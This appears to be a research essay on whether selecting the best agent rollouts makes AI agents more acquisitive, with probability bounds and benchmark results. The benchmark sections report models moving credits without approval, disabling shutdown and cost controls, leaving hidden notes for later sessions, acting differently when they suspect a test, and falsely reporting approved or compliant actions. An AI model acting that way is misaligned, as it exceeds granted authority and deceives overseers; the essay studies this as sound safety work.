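# Testing whether selecting the best rollouts makes AI agents more acquisitive

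## Why keeping the best rollout could favour acquisition

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task by alternating between actions and observations. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and decides on the next step. A rollout, which many papers call a "trajectory", is one complete run on a task, including every action and observation. Language models choose their output partly at random, so an agent that fails a task on one rollout may well solve it on the next. Developers therefore run the agent several times and keep the rollout with the best score, or train the next version of the agent on the rollouts that scored well.

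In some rollouts, the agent gives itself administrator rights it doesn't need, copies a password it finds, or leaves a process running after the work is over. These are examples of acquisition, which means gaining or keeping permissions, resources or the ability to continue running beyond what the task needs or the rules allow. If rollouts with acquisition also tend to score better, selecting by score will make acquisition more common. Instrumental drift is this increase, measured against the unselected agent on the same tasks. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured it from end to end, although several have measured parts of it.

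The base policy is the agent before any selection. The selector picks among the candidates, and may be a test suite, a scoring model, a simulator or another AI acting as judge. If 2% of unselected rollouts and 5% of selected rollouts show some behaviour, its base rate is 2% and its selected rate is 5%. Its enrichment factor is the selected rate divided by the base rate, which here is 2.5.

### Imitation, and what selection adds to it

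An agent that has only learned to copy people may not be very acquisitive. Cohen and Hutter argue this for the most extreme case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that seized control and let people die out would therefore be "an extremely poor imitation of any human", and easy to tell from one. On this argument, training is safe in this respect because it pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from people.

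Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper answering six arguments to the contrary. One is that "accomplish X optimally" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner might settle on the simpler idea and act in ways no human would. They reply that the learner has to fit all of its data, and that a model which acts like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones would be an oddly cumbersome fit. They grant that this reply would fail for a dataset made up entirely of optimally planned actions, but they are unsure how anyone could build one, because people generally cannot recognise which actions are optimally planned.

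The argument is less reassuring about acquisition on an everyday scale. Engineers sometimes ask for broad access because narrow access is a nuisance, and a good imitator will sometimes do the same, so its base rate of acquisition is low but not zero. Most commercial agents are also not pure imitators, because developers follow the training on human text with reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Cohen and Hutter make the same distinction, noting that reinforcement learners might well work out what people want, but "their actions are selected to maximize reward".

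Selecting rollouts moves a pure imitator partway across that line. Each candidate is still something the imitator would produce unaided, but a score for outcomes now determines which one is used, regardless of how closely it resembles what people do. Training on the selected rollouts goes further, because it replaces the human data with a filtered set of successes. This is only a step towards the dataset that Cohen and Hutter could not see how to construct, because a run that passes its tests is still far from an optimal plan.

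### Three ways to select

In the simplest method, best-of-N on finished rollouts, the developer draws N rollouts from the base policy, scores them all and delivers the highest-scoring one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a small scoring model called Scout picked among several attempts at each task. The picked attempts succeeded on 90.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and 78.0% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model, succeeded on 81.8% and 75.6%. The extra attempts don't help if the selector is weak. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI judges select rollouts, the best judge raised success by 22.6 percentage points, to 45.5%, when choosing among ten rollouts, while selection by GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than a single unselected rollout.

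Turn-level selection applies the same idea inside the rollout. Before each step the agent proposes N candidate actions, the selector picks one, and only that one runs. The next candidates start from the state that action produced. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) isolates the selector's contribution by comparing the agent's behaviour with that under a random choice among the same candidates. The selector changed the mix of actions as well as the success rate, and it kept many malformed tool calls and "doom loops" from running.

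The remaining method is to train on the selected rollouts. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the simplest version, rejection sampling fine-tuning, as a standard way to train language-model agents. Developers generate several rollouts per task, discard those that fail to solve it, and train the model to reproduce the rest. This training builds whatever the selection favoured into the agent's weights, so it appears in single rollouts without a selector.

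Theory gives some reason to expect selection to favour acquisition, but it does not show that any particular agent will be acquisitive. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the example of a Pac-Man player who can die at once, survive and eat a cherry, or survive and eat an apple. For every way of valuing these outcomes that ranks death highest, swapping death's value with that of either fruit gives two valuations that rank survival highest. The same tendency holds for many agents that do not maximise anything, provided that they are retargetable, meaning that changing a parameter such as the reward can redirect them from one outcome to another. This excludes some agents, plausibly including pure imitators. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the result to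 agents that face shutdown in a situation unlike their training, but assume that the agent learns a goal and that training draws this goal at random from all those that fit the training rewards. The behavioral selection model predicts that patterns of computation gain influence when they lead to behaviour that gets them selected. These could include patterns that seek long-term power, but *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that they could also include patterns that only seek reward, or patchworks of narrow habits, and that all of them can act alike in training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counts over reshuffled values are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on its actual values, not on permutations of them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth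 in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much it predicts, since often nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals.

The question for best-of-N is narrower and easier to test, because the agent doesn't need to have power as a goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing against an imperfect score: updating a model's weights, selecting among its samples, and rewriting a prompt that it reuses. In all three, keeping what scores well can make an error that is rare in the base model common, even if no part of the system represents that error.

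The methods differ in which behaviours they can produce. Selection returns only what the base policy has sampled, so finding a rare behaviour takes many draws. Updating the weights can make a behaviour that almost never happened common across all inputs. People can read a prompt, but a short edit to it can have large effects. In one production system that Wahi describes, a rewritten prompt raised the pass rate on one of a judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects did not improve. Any of these methods could spread acquisition if the score ignores it. For example, a test suite that checks only whether the program works gives full marks to an agent that made itself administrator along the way.

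### How far selection can move a rate

Suppose that a share p of the base policy's rollouts on some task show acquisition, and that the N candidates are independent draws. The selected rollout is one of the N, so it can show acquisition only if at least one of them does. All N are free of it with probability (1 − p)^N. The selected rate is therefore at most

1 − (1 − p)^N

whatever the selector does. With p = 2% and N = 16, the chance that no candidate shows the behaviour is 0.98^16, or 72.4%, which leaves a cap of 27.6%. That would be an enrichment factor of almost 14. Only a selector that takes the acquiring rollout every time there is one reaches the cap, so the figure is no forecast. It does show what a test has to be able to rule out: a behaviour that someone would see twice in a hundred ordinary rollouts could in principle turn up in more than a quarter of the delivered ones.

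Turn-level selection can exceed this cap. Suppose an agent must find a credential and then use it to acquire something. It finds the credential in 10% of rollouts and uses it in 20% of those, so acquisition happens in 2% of rollouts. If a selector sees four candidates at each step and picks the acquiring action whenever there is one, the two chances rise to 34% and 59%, and acquisition happens in 20% of rollouts. Best-of-4 on finished rollouts could reach at most 7.8%. The cap still holds at each single turn, but selection at one turn determines which situations the agent meets at the next.

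There is also a limit on how far best-of-N can shift the policy as a whole. The shift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the selected policy and its probability under the base policy, then averages over the selected policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Many papers had stated that the divergence of best-of-N equals log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this expression is an upper bound and that the true value can be far lower. Its smallest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse output only if all N draws produce it, which has probability 1/2^N. As N increases, the policy soon returns the better output almost every time,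 so its divergence levels off at log 2, about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing without limit.

This bound is loose for a rare behaviour. At N = 16 it is 1.84, and a divergence that large would by itself permit a rise from 2% to about 63%, well above the 27.6% that the simple count of candidates allows. A larger shift is also not necessarily a worse one. Wahi constructs a case with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a scorer that wrongly gives the second full marks. One set of policies reaches a divergence of 0.280 by moving away from the second output, and overstates quality by at most a third, which is what the base policy already does. Another set reaches only 0.013 but moves towards the second output, and overstates quality by 0.4. An experiment on acquisition therefore has to count acquisitive behaviour directly.

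### Pass/fail scores and graded scores

The cap doesn't depend on how the selector works. We can say much more about one very common kind of selector, a test suite that only passes or fails a rollout. Suppose again that 2% of rollouts involve acquisition. Those rollouts succeed 90% of the time, and the rest succeed 30% of the time. These figures are invented, and the gap between the two success rates is deliberately large.

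Out of 1,000 rollouts, 20 show acquisition, and 18 of those succeed. Of the other 980, 294 succeed. Acquisition therefore appears in 18 of the 312 successes (5.8%) and 2 of the 688 failures (about 0.3%). A pass/fail selector scores all successes equally, so it picks at random among the candidates that passed, and its pick has a 5.8% chance of containing acquisition. If all N candidates failed, which happens with probability 0.688^N, it picks among the failures instead. The selected rate is thus a weighted average of 5.8% and 0.3%, and the weight on 0.3% approaches zero as N grows.

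| N | Cap for any selector | Pass/fail selector | Graded selector that ranks successful acquirers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 5.8% | 25.2% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 5.8% | 68.7% |

Under pass/fail scoring, nearly all of the drift occurs by N = 8. Running the agent 64 times instead of 16 takes four times as much compute and adds almost no drift, because once the pool contains a success, no further rollout can score higher.

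At the plateau, the enrichment factor is the success rate of rollouts with the behaviour divided by the success rate of all rollouts. Here that is 90% divided by 31.2%, or 2.9. Since no success rate exceeds 100%, the factor can be at most 1.11 on a task the agent already solves nine times in ten. On a task it solves one time in a hundred, the factor can be as high as 100 if the behaviour is rare enough before selection. Drift from pass/fail selection should therefore be easiest to find on hard tasks. Selection can also make acquisition rarer. If acquisition lowered a rollout's success rate to 10%, selection would reduce the share of acquisitive rollouts from 2% to 0.7%.

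Graded scores remove the plateau because the selector can keep choosing among successes. If the score rewards speed, and extra permissions make a successful agent faster, then the acquiring rollouts rank highest and the selected rate keeps rising, as in the last column of the table. The exact calculation starts from the probability that a single rollout scores at or below a given level. The best of N rollouts does so only if all N do, so its probability is the single-rollout probability raised to the power N. Beirami and colleagues derive the full distribution of the selected output this way.

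Wahi works through a case with five possible outputs. The rarest has a base probability of 0.5% and is nearly worthless, with a true value of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a faulty scorer ranks it highest. Its selected rate equals the cap, 1 − 0.995^N, which is 7.7% at N = 16, 39% at N = 100 and more than 99% at N = 1,000. As N grows, the average true value of the selected output rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.1 as the nearly worthless output displaces the others. With graded scores, a behaviour that scores well but not best can be selected more often at moderate N and less often again at large N.

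With pass/fail scores, the ceiling on acquisition holds for any amount of sampling from a fixed agent, but a few rounds of retraining can exceed it. Suppose a developer trains the agent on all its successful rollouts, and the new version acquires as often as those rollouts did. Its base rate is now 5.8%. If the success rates stay at 90% with acquisition and 30% without, each further round triples the odds of acquisition, raising the rate to 15.5% after the second round, 35.5% after the third and 62.3% after the fourth. Real training copies rollouts less exactly. The success rates will also change, and selection will stop favouring acquisition once rollouts without it succeed as often as rollouts with it.

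### What comes along with success

These calculations don't depend on why acquiring rollouts succeed more often. Sometimes acquisition causes the success, as it would on a task whose official route is blocked. But selection raises the rate of acquisition just as surely when acquisition is only correlated with success.

A hypothetical agent is unusually thorough in 10% of its rollouts. Thorough rollouts succeed 90% of the time, and in a fifth of them the agent also takes permissions it never uses. In the other rollouts it takes no unused permissions and succeeds 30% of the time, so acquisition occurs in 2% of all rollouts. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 360 succeed, and 18 of those (5%) contain acquisition. Pass/fail selection would raise the rate from 2% towards 5%, even though the permissions contributed nothing to success.

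A developer can forbid acquisition without losing performance only if acquisition does not help the agent succeed. If it does help, a ban will lower the success rate, and selection will keep favouring rollouts that get around the ban. The acquisition rate among selected rollouts is not enough to distinguish the two cases. An experimenter would have to remove the permission and see whether success falls.

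Selecting rollouts by outcome can also select bad steps within them, a problem already known from its effect on quality. *ROSS* (2026) starts by keeping the rollouts that pass an outcome check, but a model can reach the right final answer by an invalid derivation. A second language model therefore reviews each successful rollout and marks the passages worth learning from, and training uses only those. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* reports that failed rollouts can also contain many steps that are not mistakes. In a manual check of 20 rollouts, at most 24% of the steps in unresolved ones were mistakes. Under plain rejection sampling, if an agent acquires permissions it doesn't need during a successful rollout, that step becomes a training example like any other.

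The selector compares rollouts of the same task, so the relevant success rates are those within a single task. If an agent took more permissions on easy tasks than on hard ones, acquisition could correlate with success across a whole benchmark even if the acquiring rollouts did no better than the rest on each task. Selection would then produce no drift.

In practice, experimenters have to estimate these rates from a limited number of rollouts. If the base rate is 2%, a sample of 100 rollouts has a 13% chance of containing no acquisition. Studies usually report this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval or a p-value. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were really no difference. *On Turn-Level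 Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* reports a p-value below 0.01 for every behaviour it compares with random selection, except one model's repetition of the same command.

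## A terminal benchmark that counts permissions, resources and persistence

The worked examples so far used invented success and acquisition rates. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured real ones in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten language models ordinary office and engineering jobs in a Linux terminal, each with a shortcut that helps finish the job but usually breaks a policy. They kept every run, so their results are base rates. For each run they recorded separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it took the shortcut, because both are needed to predict the effect of selection.

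The benchmark takes its name from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as money, access and continued operation. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues use "IC behaviour" only as a label for the shortcuts themselves and make no claim about what causes them.

### Seven jobs and their shortcuts

Policy documents and instructions in the workspace describe an official route for every job. The agent can also discover a shortcut among the tools and files, but the prompt never mentions it. In the budget job, for example, a platform team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent is allowed to scale down the team's own services, request an extension and record its decision. The workspace also contains a tool that moves credits from another team, but the usual policy requires the finance department's approval for this.

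| Job | Official route | Shortcut | Shortcut runs (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud budget | Scale down services, request an extension | Move credits from another team without approval | 37 |
| Staged deployment | Deploy in stages, pause for maintenance | Override or tamper with the maintenance controls | 19 |
| Research machine due for shutdown | Analyse the data, submit through the official tool | Subvert the shutdown controls or forge the submission | 17 |
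| Model-training run due for termination | Save the weights, request an extension | Disable or change the cost and shutdown controls | 6 |
| Processor queue | Use the assigned account, request more quota | Submit under an elevated account assigned to someone else | 4 |
| Support desk | Hand over through the approved queue | Leave hidden notes for later sessions | 2 |
| Ledger audit | Reconcile the ledger, run the validator | Make a transfer into a restricted reserve so that the audit passes | 1 |

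The counts come from the project's website, also called *Instrumental Choices*. The budget job concerns resources and the processor queue concerns permissions. Four jobs concern persistence in a loose sense, and they account for 44 of the 86 shortcut runs. On the research machine, what persists is the computer the agent is working on, and at the support desk it is the agent's own notes. In the other two jobs it is somebody's deployment or training run, which the agent has been told to look after.

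Some of these shortcuts are not acquisition. The ledger transfer gains the agent only a passed audit. A forged submission on the research machine gets the same label as a disabled shutdown script, although only disabling the script keeps anything running. A study of drift would have to split these labels before counting.

### Scoring the environment, not the transcript

Programs score each run by checking the files, records and services in its environment, for instance to see whether credits moved between teams or which account submitted the job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues chose this method because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

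The agent's final message is no more reliable. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash moved the credits without approval and then reported a "finance-approved credit transfer". An AI judge that reads only final messages could give that run full marks. Such errors spoil measurements, and they can also make a selector favour acquisition.

A snapshot of the environment at the end of a run can also miss tampering. In one training-run job, Gemini 3.1 Pro killed the program that enforces the cost limit and deleted its schedule. It then decided that it had misread the protocol, restored the schedule and exported the weights by the approved route. Its final message claimed that it had avoided bypassing the controls. The scorer still labelled the run as a shortcut because it registers tampering even when the agent later repairs it, which a comparison of the schedule before and after the run could have missed.

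The scorers also produce some false positives. Three language models independently coded the 86 positive runs, and a model-assisted review checked the doubtful ones. This audit supported the finding of a shortcut in 83 runs. In two of the others, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had apparently only read files, using commands that contained a word associated with writing. Those were Sonnet's only two positives, so its true count is probably zero. In the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro moved an official file, which set off a check for forgery. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept all three in their totals. After reading the transcripts, they also added two runs by Kimi K2.6 that the scorers had marked invalid.

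### Eight versions of each job

Each job comes in eight variants. Most differ from the baseline in a single condition, so comparing one of these with the baseline isolates that condition. Ten models attempted every variant of every job three times, for a total of 1,680 runs, or 210 per variant. The counts below follow from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report, and they add up to the published total.

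| Variant | Shortcut policy | What is different | Shortcut runs (of 210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Forbidden | Baseline | 4 |
| B | Forbidden | Someone is watching | 6 |
| C | Vague | The policy is unclear | 14 |
| D | Forbidden | Success is critical | 4 |
| E | Forbidden | Success is critical, and the framing is existential | 3 |
| F | Permitted | The shortcut is allowed and useful | 17 |
| G | Permitted | The shortcut is allowed but useless | 1 |
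| H | Forbidden | The official route is blocked | 37 |

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86, with rates of 17.3% and 16.7%. The other eight models together took it in 2.2% of their runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each, though their true rates could still be as high as about 2%. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues resampled both jobs and models to see how much the gap between the Gemini models and the rest depended on the particular jobs and models tested, and found a 95% interval of 3.4 to 28.4 percentage points.

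Three jobs (the budget, the deployment and the research machine) account for 73 of the 86 cases. The distribution is even more uneven across pairs of model and job. Gemini 3 Flash moved the credits in 17 of its 24 budget runs, while 47 of the 70 pairs contain no shortcut. This unevenness matters later because a selector chooses only among one agent's runs on one task.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate from 4 in 210 (1.9%) to 37 in 210 (17.6%). Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. The blocked variant measures an agent's ability to get round the obstacle as well as its willingness, so a model with a low count may not have found a way.

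Variants F and G provide a control that would be valuable in any test of drift. The policy permits the shortcut in both, but it helps with the job only in F. Agents took the shortcut 17 times in F and once in G, a drop of 7.6 percentage points, so they were not taking credits and accounts merely because they could.

The same two variants would help explain a rise in a selected agent's shortcut rate. If selection raises the rate in F but not in G, the agent has become more likely to use shortcuts that work. A rise in G needs another explanation, because the shortcut there cannot improve the score. Selection could have favored another trait that does improve the score, such as thoroughness, and increased shortcut use along with it, or retraining could have made the agent more acquisitive in general. With a base count of one in 210, though, only a large rise in G would be detectable.

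Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which could lower every number in the table. A search of the transcripts found 11 runs in which the model clearly suspected a test, and in ten of those it avoided the shortcut. The search could not detect unexpressed suspicion.

### Requested, granted, used and kept

For each permission or resource, it helps to record whether the agent requested it, whether someone granted it, whether the agent used it, and whether the agent still had it at the end of the run. A single yes-or-no label for the whole run leaves out most of the information needed to study acquisition.

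In the budget job, an agent that files for an extension has requested credits, but nobody has granted them if the extension is still pending when the run ends. An agent that moves another team's credits has used a power that nobody granted. In the training-run job, Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted and repaired the schedule, which counts as a power used but not kept. Hidden notes at the support desk count as kept because they are meant to outlast the session.

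Requests alone cannot show drift. Agents that follow the policy make requests through the official channel, and agents that break the rules often try that channel before they do. In 74 of the 83 shortcut runs that the audit supported, the agent tried the official route before taking the shortcut. If selection favoured more persistent agents, requests would probably rise in compliant runs too. The informative events are grants larger than the task needs, use without a grant, and access that continues after the work ends.

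The permissions an agent receives depend on the approval system as well as on the agent. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged every action that three coding agents submitted to their automatic permission checkers. Codex proposed 84 actions outside the user's intended scope, and its checker approved 78. Claude Code proposed 24, and its checker approved 13. An experimenter who counted only approved actions could mistake the effect of a different checker for a change in the agent.

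Their data also show a difficulty in defining what is "allowed". Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool outputs. When the rules were written into the request, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions across 384 repeated tasks. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Overeager Coding Agents*. When they deleted the passage that spelled out the permitted scope from otherwise identical prompts, the share of Claude Code runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. A drift test that states every limit in the prompt may therefore start from a base rate near zero, and best-of-N cannot select actions that the agent never samples. *Instrumental Choices* partly avoids this by putting the rules in documents that the agent has to find. In 69 of the 83 supported cases, the agent had opened a document that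 set out the boundary before it acted.

A record of shell commands alone would undercount use, because coding agents also read and edit files through built-in tools that bypass the shell. Qu and colleagues therefore combined a shell log with each agent's own event log and with snapshots of the file system before and after the run.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, built a counter for use that allows for what each task needs. They rate every action from 0 to 1 on six scales: changing data, executing code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, breadth of effect, and leaving something that lasts beyond the intended operation. A rollout's rating on each scale is the highest that any of its actions reached. If *z* is that rating and *r* is the level that suffices for the task, the excess is

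max(*z* − *r*, 0)

on each scale separately. An agent that needed to write a file but also left a background job running would therefore show an excess on the last scale even if its other ratings were fine. Blocked attempts count too. This is important for drift, because a sandbox that stops every attempt would otherwise make an increasingly acquisitive agent look harmless.

Tu and Tu then used the measure as part of a training reward. For each task, they sampled eight rollouts from a small Qwen model, scored them with a penalty for excess authority, and reinforced the better-scoring ones. Excess-authority events fell from 4.56% of test episodes to 0.79%, while task success rose to 99.27%. Selecting high-scoring rollouts therefore need not make an agent more acquisitive if the score penalises acquisition.

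*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether agents take lasting access. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios, each with three standard tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which can do the job. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, to test whether the agent then switches to a more powerful one. Six of the eleven models tested did so too early in more than 30% of scenarios. The paper also splits the scenarios by the kind of excess privilege on offer, including access that persists for longer than the task requires. This kind was the most common for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 16.5% and 6.6%, but one of the less common for Qwen3-8B, so a single total would hide how models differ in taking persistent access.

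Changing which calls are counted can reverse the conclusion. ToolPrivBench counts a high-privilege call only if the agent has not yet tried all three standard tools. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the benchmark in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) and also counted later calls, which were just as unnecessary because every standard tool works on the second attempt. When they added privilege labels to the tool descriptions, the share of scenarios in which DeepSeek-v3.2 made an early high-privilege call fell from 18.6% to 5.7%, but the share with a high-privilege call at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%.

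Some benchmarks measure how far an agent exceeds what a task requires. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of tools an agent called by the number it needed. Seven models had average ratios between 1.18 and 2.39. The ratio can mislead, since an agent that skips one necessary tool and calls one unnecessary tool still scores 1. The model with the lowest ratio also left out necessary tools most often. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks skills on a five-level scale and compares the agent's choice with the lowest level that suffices. Ten models picked too broad a skill, or none, for between 35.5% and 52.7% of requests.

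All of these measures require knowing what would have been enough, and sometimes there is more than one answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two permissions can both be sufficient and minimal without either containing the other. If a counter accepts only one of them, it will record acquisition whenever the agent picks the other, so it should accept both.

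### Selection when the official route is open

None of these benchmarks applied a selector, but *Instrumental Choices* reports enough data to work out what effect a selector could have. In the seven variants with an open official route, agents completed 1,454 of 1,470 runs (98.9%) and took the shortcut in 49 (3.3%).

Only 1.1% of runs failed, so the effect of pass/fail selection plateaus at a low level. The enrichment factor can be at most 1/0.989, or 1.011, which would move the rate from 3.33% to 3.37%. A single job with more failures could have a larger factor, but the pooled rate still could not rise by more than 1.1 percentage points. This is because picking at random among the runs that passed is equivalent to keeping the first run if it passes and replacing it with a passing run if it fails, so selection changes only the 1.1% of runs that failed.

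Selecting rollouts by a graded score, such as one for speed, could have a larger effect, but the benchmark has no such score, so its data cannot show how large that effect would be.

Ordinary test suites are closer to the pass/fail case. *SNARE* (2026) found unauthorised actions in 19.51% of benign coding tasks and notes that suites built to check task completion count such runs as successes. These suites become dangerous when successes without unauthorised actions are rare.

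### Selection when the official route is blocked

Two runs of the budget job show how a blocked route changes the selector's effect. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 faced the same shortfall of 900 credits, with six hours left before the service would slow down. Both scaled down the team's services, which cut the shortfall to 500. GPT-5.5 then requested an extension, reported that the problem remained and stopped, so its run counts as a failure. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, and its run counts as a success.

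Across all the blocked jobs, 12.0% of the 208 valid runs reached completion, which is 25 runs. Suppose that every one of them used the shortcut. Of the 37 shortcut runs, 25 then succeeded and 12 failed. If all 210 blocked runs came from a single agent on a single task, best-of-8 would work as follows:

- All eight candidates fail with probability 0.88^8, or 36%. The selector then picks among failures, about 6.5% of which used the shortcut.
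- In the remaining 64% of cases at least one candidate succeeds, and the one selected has used the shortcut.

The selected rate would be 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.065, or about 66%, up from about 18% without selection. The most any selector could reach at N = 8 is 79%. This is an illustration from pooled data, not an observed result.

Its main assumption is plausible but unconfirmed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe the blocked jobs as impossible to complete without the shortcut, and no run completed one by the official route. But they do not report how many completed runs were labelled as using the shortcut. They have published the transcripts, so a count would settle the question.

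The pooling is a more serious problem, and it makes the 66% too high. Across all eight variants, shortcuts turned up in only 23 of the 70 pairings of a model with a job. If the other 47 never produce one, the average rate in the blocked jobs cannot exceed 33%, however many runs are sampled. Selection also cannot raise the rate much where shortcuts are already common. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked variant with the two Gemini models on the three jobs with the most shortcuts, 13 of 18 runs took one, so the enrichment factor there cannot exceed 1.4. The largest factors should occur where an agent takes the shortcut only occasionally, but three blocked runs per pairing are too few to find many of those cases.

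### A case where the successes can be separated

ToolPrivBench fills part of this gap because its high-privilege tools always work, so every run that calls one counts as complete. Dividing the share of all runs that include a high-privilege call by the share of runs completed therefore gives the share of completed runs that include one. The table gives this figure for Parkinson and colleagues' eight models, tested without privilege labels or special instructions.

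| Model | High-privilege call, all runs | Completed | High-privilege call, completed runs | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 19.9% | 40% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 66.9% | 24% | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 66.7% | 94% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 76.8% | 92% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 82.0% | 16% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 92.8% | 94% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 96.0% | 80% | 1.0 |
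| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | 99.4% | 88% | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest base rate and by far the highest enrichment factor. It usually tried each standard tool once, received three errors, then stopped and reported the problem, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. The benchmark counts these runs as failures, so a developer who trained only on completed runs would discard most of the examples of this restraint, and 40% of the remaining examples would contain an unnecessary use of high privilege.

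That 40% comes from filtering a dataset, not from best-of-N selection. Parkinson and colleagues ran each scenario once, with the randomness in the model's output set to zero, so there were no repeated attempts to choose among. Some of the difference could come from which scenarios the model finished. The benchmark also builds in an advantage for high privilege by guaranteeing that the tools succeed, whereas a real administrator tool can fail like any other.

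A plain instruction to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's high-privilege calls to 2.0% of runs and raised its completions to 32.0%, which brings the rate of high-privilege calls among completed runs down to about 6%. The instruction helped because it directed the model to a permitted way of finishing.

When no such way exists, selection still favors shortcuts even if fewer runs take them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried three remedies in their follow-up with the Gemini models, and each cut the number of shortcut runs from 13 in 18 to 4 in 18. Two of the remedies were reminders of the policy, and most of the runs that obeyed ended without completing the job. A pass/fail selector would reject those runs and keep any shortcut runs that succeeded. The third remedy let the agent report that the official route was blocked, and a valid report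 counted as completion. Fourteen of the 18 runs ended that way. Pass/fail selection would keep all 14, so shortcut runs could make up at most 4 in 18 of the selected runs, the same share as before selection.

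## Coding agents whose every action is picked from several

The estimates for *Instrumental Choices* and ToolPrivBench are inferences about what a selector would do, based on unselected runs. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues tested real selectors in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (November 2026). They gave coding agents the same tasks with and without turn-level selection, and recorded which kinds of action the selectors picked. They were not studying acquisition and did not measure it directly, but their main comparison would suit a test of drift, and a few of their ratings are closely related to acquisition.

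### Two agents, two selectors

The agents worked through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each task has its own computer environment, a solution written by a person, and tests that check whether the agent succeeded (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026). Version 2.1, released in May, fixes 28 tasks from the previous version (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026).

K2-Horizon-375B and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B proposed the actions. Without selection, they pass 73.3% and 47.5% of attempts, respectively. Two stronger models, Kimi-K3 and Deepseek-v4.1-Flash, selected from the proposed actions. Bhandari and colleagues ran every pairing with four and with eight candidates per turn. They made four attempts at each task, for a total of 2,848 attempts with selection and 712 without.

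At each turn, the selector reads the task, everything the agent has done so far, the terminal's output and the candidate commands, but not the reasoning behind the candidates. It is instructed to pick the candidate "most likely to make correct, genuine progress toward completing the task", and to penalise repeated failures and premature submissions. The instructions contain nothing about permissions or staying within the scope of the task.

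Selection raised K2-Horizon's pass rate to 77.9% at N = 4 and 76.7% at N = 8. It raised Qwen3.6's to 52.8% at N = 4 and 55.2% at N = 8. It also increased the number of output tokens by a factor of 3.6 to 8.7.

Turn-level selection runs only the chosen action, so it needs one copy of the environment, whereas best-of-N on finished rollouts needs N. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on somebody's own computer has only one copy. Turn-level selection is therefore more likely than best-of-N to be used on real files with real credentials.

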